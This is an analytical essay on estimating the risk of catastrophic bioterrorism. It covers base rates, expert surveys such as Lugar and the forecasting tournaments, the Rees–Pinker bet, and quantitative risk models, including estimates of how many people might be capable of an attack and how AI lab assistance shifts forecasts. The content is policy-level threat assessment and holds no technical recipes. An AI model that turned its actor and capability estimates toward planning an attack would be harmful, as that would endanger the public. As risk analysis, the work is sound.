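The number of deaths an analyst expects from a biological attack depends on which past events they start from. Past bioterrorism suggests a few deaths, pandemics suggest millions, and terrorism in general suggests a number in between. In *The Risk of Catastrophic Terrorism*, Mohtadi and Murshid (2009) applied extreme-value methods, which are used to study the largest events in a series, to about 26,000 observations of terrorism from 1968 to 2006. They concluded that a credible worst case would kill 5,000 to 10,000 people.

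The effect on the estimated risk of extinction is enormous. For deaths from all kinds of terrorism, Clauset and colleagues found a much thinner tail, with an exponent of 1.38 in the form used above. Their curve begins at 12 deaths, and 547 of 9,101 fatal attacks killed at least that many people. Extending it to 5 billion deaths, with about 240 fatal attacks a year and the same 10% chance of extinction, gives an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 550 billion a year. That is about 800,000 times lower than the figure from chemical and biological attacks. Both figures come from the same method and database, and neither deserves much trust.

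There is also no neutral way to choose a reference class. A narrow class contains the most similar cases but very few of them, while a broad class contains thousands that may have little to do with the question. Using one class for everything is a mistake. Mass shootings are reasonable evidence of how many people want to kill indiscriminately, and pandemics of what happens once a disease is spreading. Neither shows how many of the people with that desire could start an epidemic, which is the quantity in dispute.

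The record of smaller attacks gives defenders of base rates a good argument. If attackers had a serious chance of killing everyone this century, we would expect some biological attacks to have already killed thousands or millions of people, because smaller disasters usually come before the largest ones. No terrorist or lone actor has carried out a biological attack on that scale.

The argument is weaker if the worst attacks and the smaller ones would come from different people. Most terrorists want to frighten a government or win supporters, so their attacks come in many sizes. Someone who thinks the world would be better off without humans has no use for an attack that kills a thousand people, and might regard it as pointless cruelty. Such a person would carry out no smaller attacks and would leave evidence of failed plans at most. Medium-sized outcomes are also less likely with contagious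 agents than with bombs, because an outbreak tends either to die out early or to keep growing until something stops it.

Very few known plotters have tried to end humanity with disease. RISE, a Chicago group of the early 1970s, clearly wanted to kill most of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add Aum Shinrikyo, which they say sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction. Thorstad says the research record clearly shows that this is false. If Thorstad is right, the reference class has about one member, and a rate based on one case is hardly better than a guess.

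### Have the causes of rarity gone away?

A low base rate is a much better guide if we know why it is low and have reason to think the cause will last. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, reports that they consider biological weapons hard to make and bad as weapons. Attackers can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating their own side first would give them away. Olvera adds that a tool that helps people plan a biological attack will usually help them plan a bombing too, so it needn't change which weapon they choose.

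This explains well why groups with political goals avoid biology, but it doesn't cover the rare person who wants to kill tens of millions. No bomb that such a person could build would do it, and nuclear weapons are practically impossible for individuals to obtain, so a pandemic has no easier substitute. The difficulty of the work is the only item on Olvera's list that protects against such a person.

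That difficulty is hard to measure. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many people in American universities have the skills and laboratory access to misuse viral genomes. One said 6,000 to 10,000 and the other said 40 to 70. If specialists disagree by a factor of 100 about today's number, they could easily miss a tenfold increase over the next decade. Olvera accepts that automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs, and that economic upheaval could produce more people with a grievance.

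Informed people can disagree widely on this, as a 2026 exchange shows. In a long essay on biosecurity, Abhishaike Mahajan said he was not scared of states, because most have too much to lose by breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, or of individuals, because the economics of making a weapon don't favour them. He reported that everyone he had talked to generally agreed that a bioterrorist attack was unlikely.

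In reply, oliviahelens pointed out that the Soviet Union was planning a massive expansion of its programme in 1971, while governments were still negotiating the Convention, and signed it the next year anyway. As for individuals, oliviahelens argued that they can increasingly buy competence and that the barriers which stopped Aum Shinrikyo are lower today, and described an attack as "closer to an inevitability than a low probability event".

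The two may disagree less about the probability itself than they seem to, because neither specifies a time period. An event with a 1% yearly chance is unlikely in any given year but has a 63% chance of happening within a century. They may also have different events in mind. Small biological attacks have already happened, as the reply says, so Mahajan's contacts must have meant something larger.

The reply treats the Rajneeshees, Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters as strong evidence that the motive exists and that only competence is missing. Of the three, only Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people and lacked the competence to do it. The Rajneeshees wanted to make voters ill, and whoever sent the letters included warnings. The reply also calls it surprising that a serious attack hasn't happened yet, and asks why. That is the right question, but if someone's view makes fifty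 years without a serious attack surprising, those years are evidence against that view. If the chance of an attack were 10% each year, the probability of fifty years without one would be about 1 in 200.

### Who has to prove what?

Since the record can't distinguish a small risk from a tiny one, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad places it on people who give high estimates. He argues that many conceivable events have probabilities of 1 in 10 billion or far lower, so an estimate of 1 in 30 needs detailed support, and that Ord mostly offers familiar facts that sceptics also accept. Evidence that more people will have access to biotechnology doesn't show that any of them could cause an existential catastrophe with it.

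Thorstad is right that Ord's number needs a better argument than the one Thorstad describes. But the default he prefers again depends on a choice of reference class, and calling that class the default doesn't make it correct. On natural pandemics, he says nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, commenting on a repost of the essay, objects that the proper comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19.

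The burden is also hard to meet in practice, because a person who knew of a specific route to catastrophe would have good reason not to publish it. Thorstad says he has had a hard time getting proponents of high estimates to tell him directly what the threat is. Keeping the details secret may be the responsible choice, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. Secrecy is a reason to let a few trusted sceptics examine the details in private, but it does not give everyone else grounds to accept the conclusion.

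A burden of proof is also less suited to setting a budget than to a debate, because a government that rejects a 1-in-30 estimate still has to act on some other number, while a debater can reject a claim without replacing it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that when an estimate is extremely low, allowing for error in it usually raises the risk. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of extinction at 1 in 700,000, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.0000014 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1 in 90,000, and almost 90% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

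The arithmetic is correct, and it gives a reason not to trust a string of zeros. But the answer depends almost entirely on the 1% and the 1 in 1,000, both invented for the example. The same reasoning would raise the estimated probability of any disaster someone can describe, so it can't show that this one deserves more attention than the rest.

JASON recommended collecting better data before building more models. Some people told the group that the threat was too urgent for the usual scientific tests, but JASON rejected that advice as misguided. For bioterrorism, it suggested studying events between everyday incidents and catastrophe. Researchers would compile records of hoaxes, statements of intent and attempts to acquire restricted materials, then check whether these rise and fall with failed and successful small attacks. If so, an increase in these more common events could serve as a warning.

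Such a study could succeed where extrapolation to extinction can't, because new data could prove its predictions wrong within a few years. It would still have to account for people who hide or exaggerate their activities, and it would not cover the largest attacks. JASON admits that if small and large attacks have different causes, nobody could discover this from the small ones.

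## How well do experts judge the likelihood of an attack?

The historical record is not enough to determine how likely a large biological attack is, so governments and researchers have repeatedly asked specialists to estimate the probability. Most of the resulting forecasts are too vague to score or cover periods that haven't ended yet. A few forecast periods have ended without an attack, but this is weaker evidence against the experts than it appears.

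### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, asked 132 specialists on weapons of mass destruction how likely various attacks were, and 85 took part. One question was about "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". For the next ten years, answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 20% and a mean of 32.6%, and no such attack took place in that period.

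| Type of attack | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

These figures come from Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a reanalysis for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their first concern is that Lugar and his staff picked prominent people they knew, so the results apply only to that circle, even though the staff and Lugar tried to cover a range of political views. The respondents included a former defence secretary and a former CIA director but no serving officials of the Bush administration. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

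The question was also vague, because it didn't define "numerous". The median answer, a 20% chance over ten years, is about 2.2% a year, which is almost exactly the rate of fatal bioterrorist incidents on Gryphon's list (one in 43 years). That answer matches the base rate if the five deaths from the anthrax letters count as "numerous". But if the word means hundreds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance to something no terrorist had ever done with a biological agent.

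Some of the numbers don't look like considered probabilities. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over five years and also 15% over ten, although at a steady rate the ten-year figure should have been about 28%. Booker and colleagues also found a suspicious number of answers between 50% and 59%. These made up about 12% of answers across all the attack questions, compared with about 4% for each of the neighbouring ranges. Many of these people probably answered exactly 50%, which people often say when they have no idea.

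But this clustering doesn't explain the high average. About 11 of the 79 people who answered the ten-year biological question gave a figure in the 50–59% range. If they all said 50%, removing them lowers the mean only from 32.6% to about 30%.

### What ten years without an attack prove

None of the attacks happened, but the experts' estimates could still have been sound. If the true chance of a major biological attack was 32.6%, there was still a 67% chance that the decade would pass without one. Booker and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue from the lack of attacks that the experts predicted poorly, and that good predictors would nearly all have given answers below about 10%.

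Suppose someone in 2005 thought the true chance of an attack within ten years was equally likely to be 32.6% or 2%. Ten years without an attack should have lowered their confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 41%. The same decade was much stronger evidence against the highest estimates. Respondents who said 100% were wrong, and those who said 90% had given the actual outcome a one-in-ten chance.

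Taking the four types of attack together gives a slightly better test. If they were independent and the panel's mean estimates were right, the chance that none of the four would happen in ten years was 0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602, or about 20%. That is some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, but it isn't proof, because a result this likely could easily have happened by chance.

Lugar's report put the combined risk of an attack at "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten, but Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. Combining the four medians as if the attacks were independent gives 48% and 67%, so Lugar's staff may have done that and rounded up. Independence is a questionable assumption, because a group that could carry out one kind of attack might also be able to carry out another.

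### How other people used the numbers

Later documents generally quoted Lugar's percentages without his caveat. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey between 2005 and mid-2023, and only 14 of them criticised its methods or results. Another 15 raised doubts but used the numbers anyway. Of the 94 documents that quoted specific values, only 14 mentioned how much the answers varied, arguably the survey's most important result.

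Several sources misreported Lugar's figures, as Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) show in an appendix. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, published a headline giving a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, but 70% was Lugar's figure for all four kinds of attack combined. A blog post for the Homeland Security Digital Library reported probabilities of 30–40% as a 30–40% *increase* in likelihood. An academic paper described the nuclear figure as the chance of an attack on the United States, but Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

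Lugar's staff were partly responsible for this. They thought the respondents' written comments were more informative than the percentages, but they emphasized the percentages because they expected the press to use them.

### The 2008 commission

In 2008, a US commission judged that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013 unless governments acted decisively and urgently. Its members thought a biological weapon was more likely to be used than a nuclear one.

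The "unless" makes this forecast very hard to score. When no mass-casualty attack came, a defender could say that governments had acted, and nobody had specified in advance how much action would be enough. The commission also didn't make clear which weapons would count. American criminal law counts any weapon containing a toxin as a weapon of mass destruction, so a generous judge could treat the ricin letters of 2013 as fulfilling the forecast, though the commissioners surely didn't have such attacks in mind.

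The commission and the Lugar survey also drew on the same small community of American security specialists, so it would be a mistake to count them as two separate warnings. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, answered Lugar's questions and later sat on the commission.

Critics of the Lugar survey often say that security experts exaggerate threats. Booker and colleagues quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who pointed out that a greater risk makes an expert's knowledge more valuable, and the philosopher Michael Huemer, who suggested that people who already worry about security threats are the most likely to become security experts. Both mechanisms are plausible, but we can't use either to work out how far to lower the experts' estimates. People who study a threat may also worry about it because they know more about it than others do. Koblentz also warns about bias in such predictions,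 but his test, whether a confident assessment discloses its data and method, is more useful than guessing at experts' motives. The commission's forecast fails this test.

### A bet that nobody could settle

The astronomer Martin Rees made a more precise prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Under the bet's terms, which Ostertag quotes in *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties should ideally include people who need hospital treatment and exclude indirect deaths. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake.

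*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), a joint article by the two men, sets out their reasoning. Rees thought biotechnology was giving too many people the power to cause a disaster, and that rules could not be enforced worldwide, just as drug laws cannot. Pinker replied that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He also thought pessimists get too much credit, because people see them as responsible and see optimists as complacent.

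Then COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties. Pinker had won the bet if the virus came from an animal, and Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 they agreed to wait for better evidence. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two of 11 listed public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

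In December 2024 Ridley expected Pinker to win, because most of the agencies had avoided taking a position. In *Betting men*, a letter published the following week, Pinker (2024) wrote that winning the bet would not resolve the scientific question. No two agencies are known to have made the required statement by the deadline, so Pinker appears to have won. But he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, which meant he thought he had probably been wrong about the virus's origin. The origin was still in dispute in July 2026, when Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?* that the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries had rekindled the debate.

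Even if the evidence had been clear, the bet would have been little help in judging the likelihood of an attack. Rees would have won because of "bioerror", which involves no attacker. And if the stakes were equal, the bet shows only whether each man thought the chance was above or below 50%, so someone who thought it was 40% would have bet the same way as someone who thought it was 0.4%.

### Does discussion bring experts together?

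Lugar's respondents answered separately and never learned why others disagreed. A Delphi study tries to fix this by having people answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The answers are anonymous so that people can change their minds without embarrassment and don't defer to the most senior person.

Crystal Boddie and colleagues ran a two-round Delphi study of the biological weapons threat with 59 experts and published it in *Science* in 2015. The experts disagreed widely about how likely an attack was and who would probably carry it out. If they had disagreed only because some of them lacked facts that others could supply, the second round should have brought them much closer. Their disagreement suggests that they interpreted the same evidence differently, or that they couldn't share some of the relevant facts.

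The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament went further and rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The table gives median forecasts reported by Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

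| Forecast | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected number of attacks killing over 1,000 people, by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
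| Expected number of attacks killing over 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Expected number of laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 people, by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The first three rows cover any engineered pathogen, including one that escapes by accident. Each attack figure is the sum of separate forecasts for states and non-state actors.

Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the likelihood of extinction differ by a factor of 100. Persuasion was the main feature of the tournament, but the two groups didn't debate this question, so discussion couldn't narrow the gap. The organisers feared that written arguments about the worst cases would give someone ideas for an attack, so they left out the two most extreme outcomes, on which the groups disagreed most, and asked about them in private surveys before and after the tournament. By the second survey, the superforecasters' estimate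 of extinction from an engineered pathogen had fallen about tenfold, while the experts' had risen slightly.

The expert figures also rest on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Fourteen participants counted as biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey, so a median of their answers is one person's answer. Williams told a reader that the organisers had recruited some experts through groups concerned with existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than, say, people at a global health security conference. Among experts of all kinds in the tournament, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on such risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

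The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their median for the number of attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by then. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or that they had in mind some route to disaster that the questions left out. They may also have expected accidents to cause most of the harm. A simpler possibility is that they gave the most likely number of attacks instead of the expected number. Someone who sees a 10% chance of one attack should give an expected number of 0.1, but might write zero.

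The risk they forecast also changes oddly over time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the experts' forecasts for a pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity into yearly rates. For an engineered pathogen, their estimate of the risk rises from 0.18% a year before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, then drops to 0.05% for the rest of the century. They may have expected defences to catch up after 2050. But people often adjust a probability too little when the period gets longer, as Lugar's respondents apparently did with chemical attacks, and that would produce the same drop.

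### The 2025 forecast

The estimated 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths comes from a later study by the same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk in 2028, and then how that risk would change if AI models acquired certain abilities. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME story reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. The experts were better qualified than those in the tournament, with 78% holding a doctorate and 59% reporting expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

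The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

Does this mean that the experts' real forecast was 1.5%? The two figures are linked by a simple rule. If q is the chance that the ability arrives in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't, then a consistent forecaster's overall estimate is

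0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 20%. That fits with most of them expecting the ability to arrive after 2030. A forecaster who accepted these numbers and then learned that the ability had arrived should have changed their estimate to 1.5%.

A second survey suggests that forecasters in general did not. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people, some time after August 2025, about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the event was defined slightly more broadly, to include outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The respondents were a different group, and some may have assumed that safeguards would be in place. The earlier panel had put the risk at only 0.4% if AI companies adopted safeguards and the law required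 makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 1.5% as today's expert estimate. People who say that a hypothetical development would multiply a risk by five may raise their estimates much less when it happens.

The second survey defines "human-caused" to include accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. The first study uses the same phrase for nearly the same event, so its 0.3% almost certainly includes accidents. The chance of a deliberate attack must then be lower than either median, but neither figure shows by how much.

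Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The 2022 superforecasters were more pessimistic than either later panel. They expected 0.19 attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050, which works out to about 0.7% a year. That is more than twice the later figure, even though the superforecasters' estimate excludes accidents.

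### Asking better questions

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by defining the event by a number of deaths and a date, and by deciding beforehand who will rule on unclear cases. The tournament did this for laboratory escapes. If a panel of experts thinks there is a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, the outbreak counts as 0.3 of an event. Rees and Pinker could have used that rule to divide the stake in 2021 instead of waiting four years.

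The wording of a question strongly affects people's estimates of small probabilities. In a survey of the general public connected with the tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. Specialists are probably less affected, but an organiser can check by giving each half of a panel a different wording.

Panels should also include people with different reasons for taking part, such as laboratory scientists and intelligence analysts as well as those who already work on catastrophic risk. Booker and colleagues estimate that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast explain only 8% of the variation in answers to Lugar's survey. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the respondents, so a different group could have produced quite different averages.

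Nobody can now find out what those differences were, because Lugar published neither the individual answers nor the reasoning behind them. A respondent who said 60% may have known something important or may have misread the question. Booker and colleagues therefore recommend asking respondents for their reasons and for a range around each estimate. Reasons seem much more valuable than ranges, since a respondent can always make a range wide enough to avoid being wrong.

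Williams suggests asking more short-term questions, such as what share of DNA companies will screen their customers. The answers will be known within a few years, so organisers can find out who predicts well. Parry and colleagues similarly asked respondents to predict the result of a trial that tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work.

| Share of novices who complete three core tasks | With internet only | With internet and AI |
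| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents' median | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the novices most, even though they know best how hard the work is. The differences between the groups are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. Superforecasters also don't always forecast better than experts. The two groups did about equally well on 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts.

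Identifying the best short-term forecasters didn't resolve the disagreement about epidemics either. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. Once everyone had seen the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved closer together. They may have learned something, but people also drift towards a group's average when they see it, whether or not it is right.

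### Why calibration is so hard to test

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, since one outcome can't show whether 10% was right. The most common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − o)²

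A lower Brier score is better. On Lugar's ten-year biological question, the median answer of 20% scores 0.04 and an answer of 0% scores a perfect 0. The 0% answer would still score better if the true chance had been 20% and the person who gave it had not thought about the question. This kind of luck evens out over hundreds of questions, but over one or two it can determine who appears to have better judgement.

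For rarer events, the scores barely differ. In a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Waiting for more data doesn't help much, because the evidence would favour the lower rate by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without an epidemic, and the rate would not stay the same for that long. A single epidemic would be more informative than a single year without one, but it would favour the higher rate by only 5 to 1.

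Organisers could instead pool many unlikely events. A forecaster might give each of 1,000 unrelated events a 0.3% chance. About three should happen if the forecasts are right, and about 15 if the true chance is 1.5%. That would be a clear test of how well someone judges small probabilities in general. But there aren't nearly enough separate questions about biological attacks, so most of the 1,000 would have to be about other subjects, such as elections, storms and share prices. Someone who forecasts those well may still be wrong about biological attacks.

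## How are frequencies and judgements combined in a risk model?

Nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophic attack against a long run of outcomes, so analysts often break the attack into steps and estimate each one separately. Some steps have good data. For instance, governments count biology graduates, and criminologists have studied how often lone plotters give themselves away. For other steps, analysts have to ask experts or guess. A risk model multiplies these estimates, and the result can look much more reliable than the guesses behind it.

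### The 2006 event tree

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. The department borrowed the method from nuclear engineers, who use event trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each branch has a probability, which may depend on the branches before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that scenario, and multiplying that by the number of deaths gives the scenario's contribution to the risk.

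The table shows a small invented tree for a group that has decided to attack. The group chooses between weapons A and B, and the authorities stop half of all attacks.

| Attacker's choice | Do the authorities stop the attack? | Chance of this path | Deaths | Contribution to expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (80%) | No (50%) | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| B (20%) | No (50%) | 10% | 800 | 80 |
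| Either | Yes (50%) | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 480 expected deaths per attack.

The National Academies' 2008 report *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* reviewed the department's tree, which had 17 stages. Twelve were choices by the attacker, and the other five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack. The stages allowed about a billion paths in theory, but the largest tree had only 192,928 scenarios because the analysts worked through one agent at a time and many paths ended early when the attack failed.

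A full tree for one agent needed more than 5,000 probabilities. These came from experts, most of whom worked for the research contractor Battelle Memorial Institute. The experts also indicated how unsure they were. A computer then drew 500 versions of each tree, with slightly different probabilities each time, and calculated the average number of deaths and a range around it.

### Attackers react to defences

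The committee's most important objection was that the model treated an attacker's choices like the failures of a pump. Installing a backup doesn't change how likely a pump is to fail, but a terrorist who learns that a government has stockpiled a vaccine can choose a different weapon.

Suppose a new vaccine cuts deaths from weapon A in the invented tree by 90%, to 100. With fixed probabilities, the expected toll falls from 480 to 120, a reduction of 75%. But an attacker who knows about the vaccine will switch to weapon B. The expected toll is then 400, a reduction of only 17%. A government that relied on the fixed tree would think the vaccine was more than four times as valuable as it is.

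The National Academies committee wanted the department to stop asking experts how likely a terrorist was to make each choice, and instead to use a model that works out the choice from the attacker's goals and what the attacker can see of the defences. The committee admitted that this gives a conservative estimate, one that errs towards overstating the risk, because it assumes the attacker chooses well.

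Real attackers fall somewhere in between. Some plotters in the Maryland data gave up on unconventional weapons and turned to bombs, so they respond to obstacles. But Aum Shinrikyo kept trying biological weapons despite repeated failures, which an optimiser wouldn't do. An analyst could run the model both ways and treat the two answers as rough limits. If a defence looks worthwhile only when the model assumes attackers ignore it, the government probably shouldn't buy it.

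### Thousands of numbers and no total

The committee also thought the model was far more complicated than its evidence justified. For example, the elaborate treatment of the experts' uncertainty made no difference to the expected number of deaths. If branch i has an uncertain probability pᵢ and leads to cᵢ deaths, then

expected deaths = E(p₁)c₁ + E(p₂)c₂ + … + E(pₙ)cₙ

where E(pᵢ) is the average of the values that pᵢ might take. An expert who can't decide between 10% and 30% for an attack that would kill 1,000 people contributes 200 expected deaths, the same as an expert who is sure the answer is 20%. The spread does help a reader judge how far to trust the estimate. But the committee found that none of the department's analyses made use of it, and recommended asking experts for single probabilities.

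Complexity also makes mistakes harder to find. One stage of the model allowed for a terrorist who attacks again after a success. If each further attack has a chance λ of getting past the authorities, the expected number of successful attacks is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The department's formula gave 1.25. After the committee pointed out the error, the contractor's new formula gave 91. The model multiplied this number by the deaths from a single attack, so any error in it also distorted the estimated risk.

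A more basic problem was that the analysts divided every agent's risk by an undisclosed number so that the 28 averages added up to 1. A reader could see that one agent accounted for, say, a fifth of the total, but not whether the total was ten deaths a year or 10,000. The committee gave the example of new defences that cut the deaths from every agent to a third, which would have left every figure in the department's ranking unchanged.

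Relative rankings are still useful for some decisions, such as how to divide a fixed research budget among vaccines, but not for deciding how large that budget should be. Even the rankings depended on probabilities that nobody could check. A typical scenario killed tens of thousands of people or more and had a probability of around one in ten billion, given that the attacker used the agent in question. No expert has experience of events that rare, so the figure is the product of many judgements about its parts.

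The department replaced the 2006 assessment with a new edition in 2008. It had told the committee that later work would draw on a much wider pool of experts, and had promised to count illness and indirect economic losses as well as deaths. The National Academies noted that a presidential directive also called for an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such an assessment needs absolute numbers, because one agent's share of the biological risk can't be compared with one bomb's share of the nuclear risk. Another chapter of the National Academies' review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, concluded that event trees alone were not enough to model terrorism. The department classifies its results, so outsiders can't easily judge how much of this advice it took.

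### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

A model with a handful of parameters can't rank 28 agents, but a reader can see how it works. Sandberg and Nelson use one in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) to ask whether the danger comes mainly from the large number of people with few resources or from a small number of well-resourced actors.

In their model, an actor has to get through N steps to cause a biological event. The chance of success at each step depends on the actor's power, which covers things like skill, money and equipment. It follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for weak actors and close to 100% for strong ones. A simple curve of this kind is

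s(x) = 1 / (1 + c/x)

where x is the actor's power and c is the power that gives an even chance. The chance of getting through all N steps is s(x)^N. Power follows a power law, so the number of actors with power x is proportional to x^(−b), and weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones. The expected number of successes by actors with power x is therefore proportional to

x^(−b) × s(x)^N

The first factor falls as power rises and the second grows, so the answer depends on N. For example, 10,000 weak actors might each have a 10% chance of success at every step, while ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. On the curve above, these chances correspond to a power of c/9 for the weak actors and 9c for the strong ones. If everyone tries once, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.1^N for the weak actors and 10 × 0.9^N for the strong ones.

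| Number of steps | Successes by 10,000 weak actors | Successes by 10 strong actors | Strong actors' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 98% |

Sandberg and Nelson concluded that the perpetrator of a biological event would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, successes by weak actors can quickly outnumber those by strong ones. In the example, cutting the steps from five to two multiplies the weak actors' successes by 1,000 and raises the strong actors' by only 37%.

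They also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the overall chance of success most. If an actor has a 50% chance at each of three steps and a 0.1% chance at a fourth, making one of the easier steps certain doubles the overall chance, while making the hard step certain multiplies it by 1,000. A government that wants to keep weak actors out should therefore worry most about anything that lets them skip or simplify the hardest step.

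The example assumes that everyone is equally willing to try, which is doubtful if Koblentz is right about states' lack of interest in mass killing. If the strong actors in the four-step case were only a tenth as likely to try as the weak ones, their share of the successes would fall from 87% to 40%. Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion about who would be responsible therefore depends on intent as well as the number of steps.

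Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step towards a global catastrophe is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it. If so, only a well-resourced actor deliberately trying to do harm could succeed. Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, claiming they thought weak actors made up most of the danger. Sandberg and Nelson say nearly the opposite in their abstract, so the two papers are closer than Montague suggests. Montague derived the ratio from theory, without data. It applies to newly designed organisms, so it doesn't rule out a smaller epidemic caused by a known virus.

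### A lone-actor model with six parameters

Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models how likely a lone actor, or a group of up to five people, is to cause an epidemic, defined as an outbreak with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti built the model to estimate how future AI systems might change the risk, which requires a baseline without them.

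The model multiplies six parameters: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would succeed operationally, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and others. This table uses his published central values. The figures for capable people and attacks are products of these values.

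| | Biology doctorates | Science bachelors | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would then succeed operationally | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| **Capable people** | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
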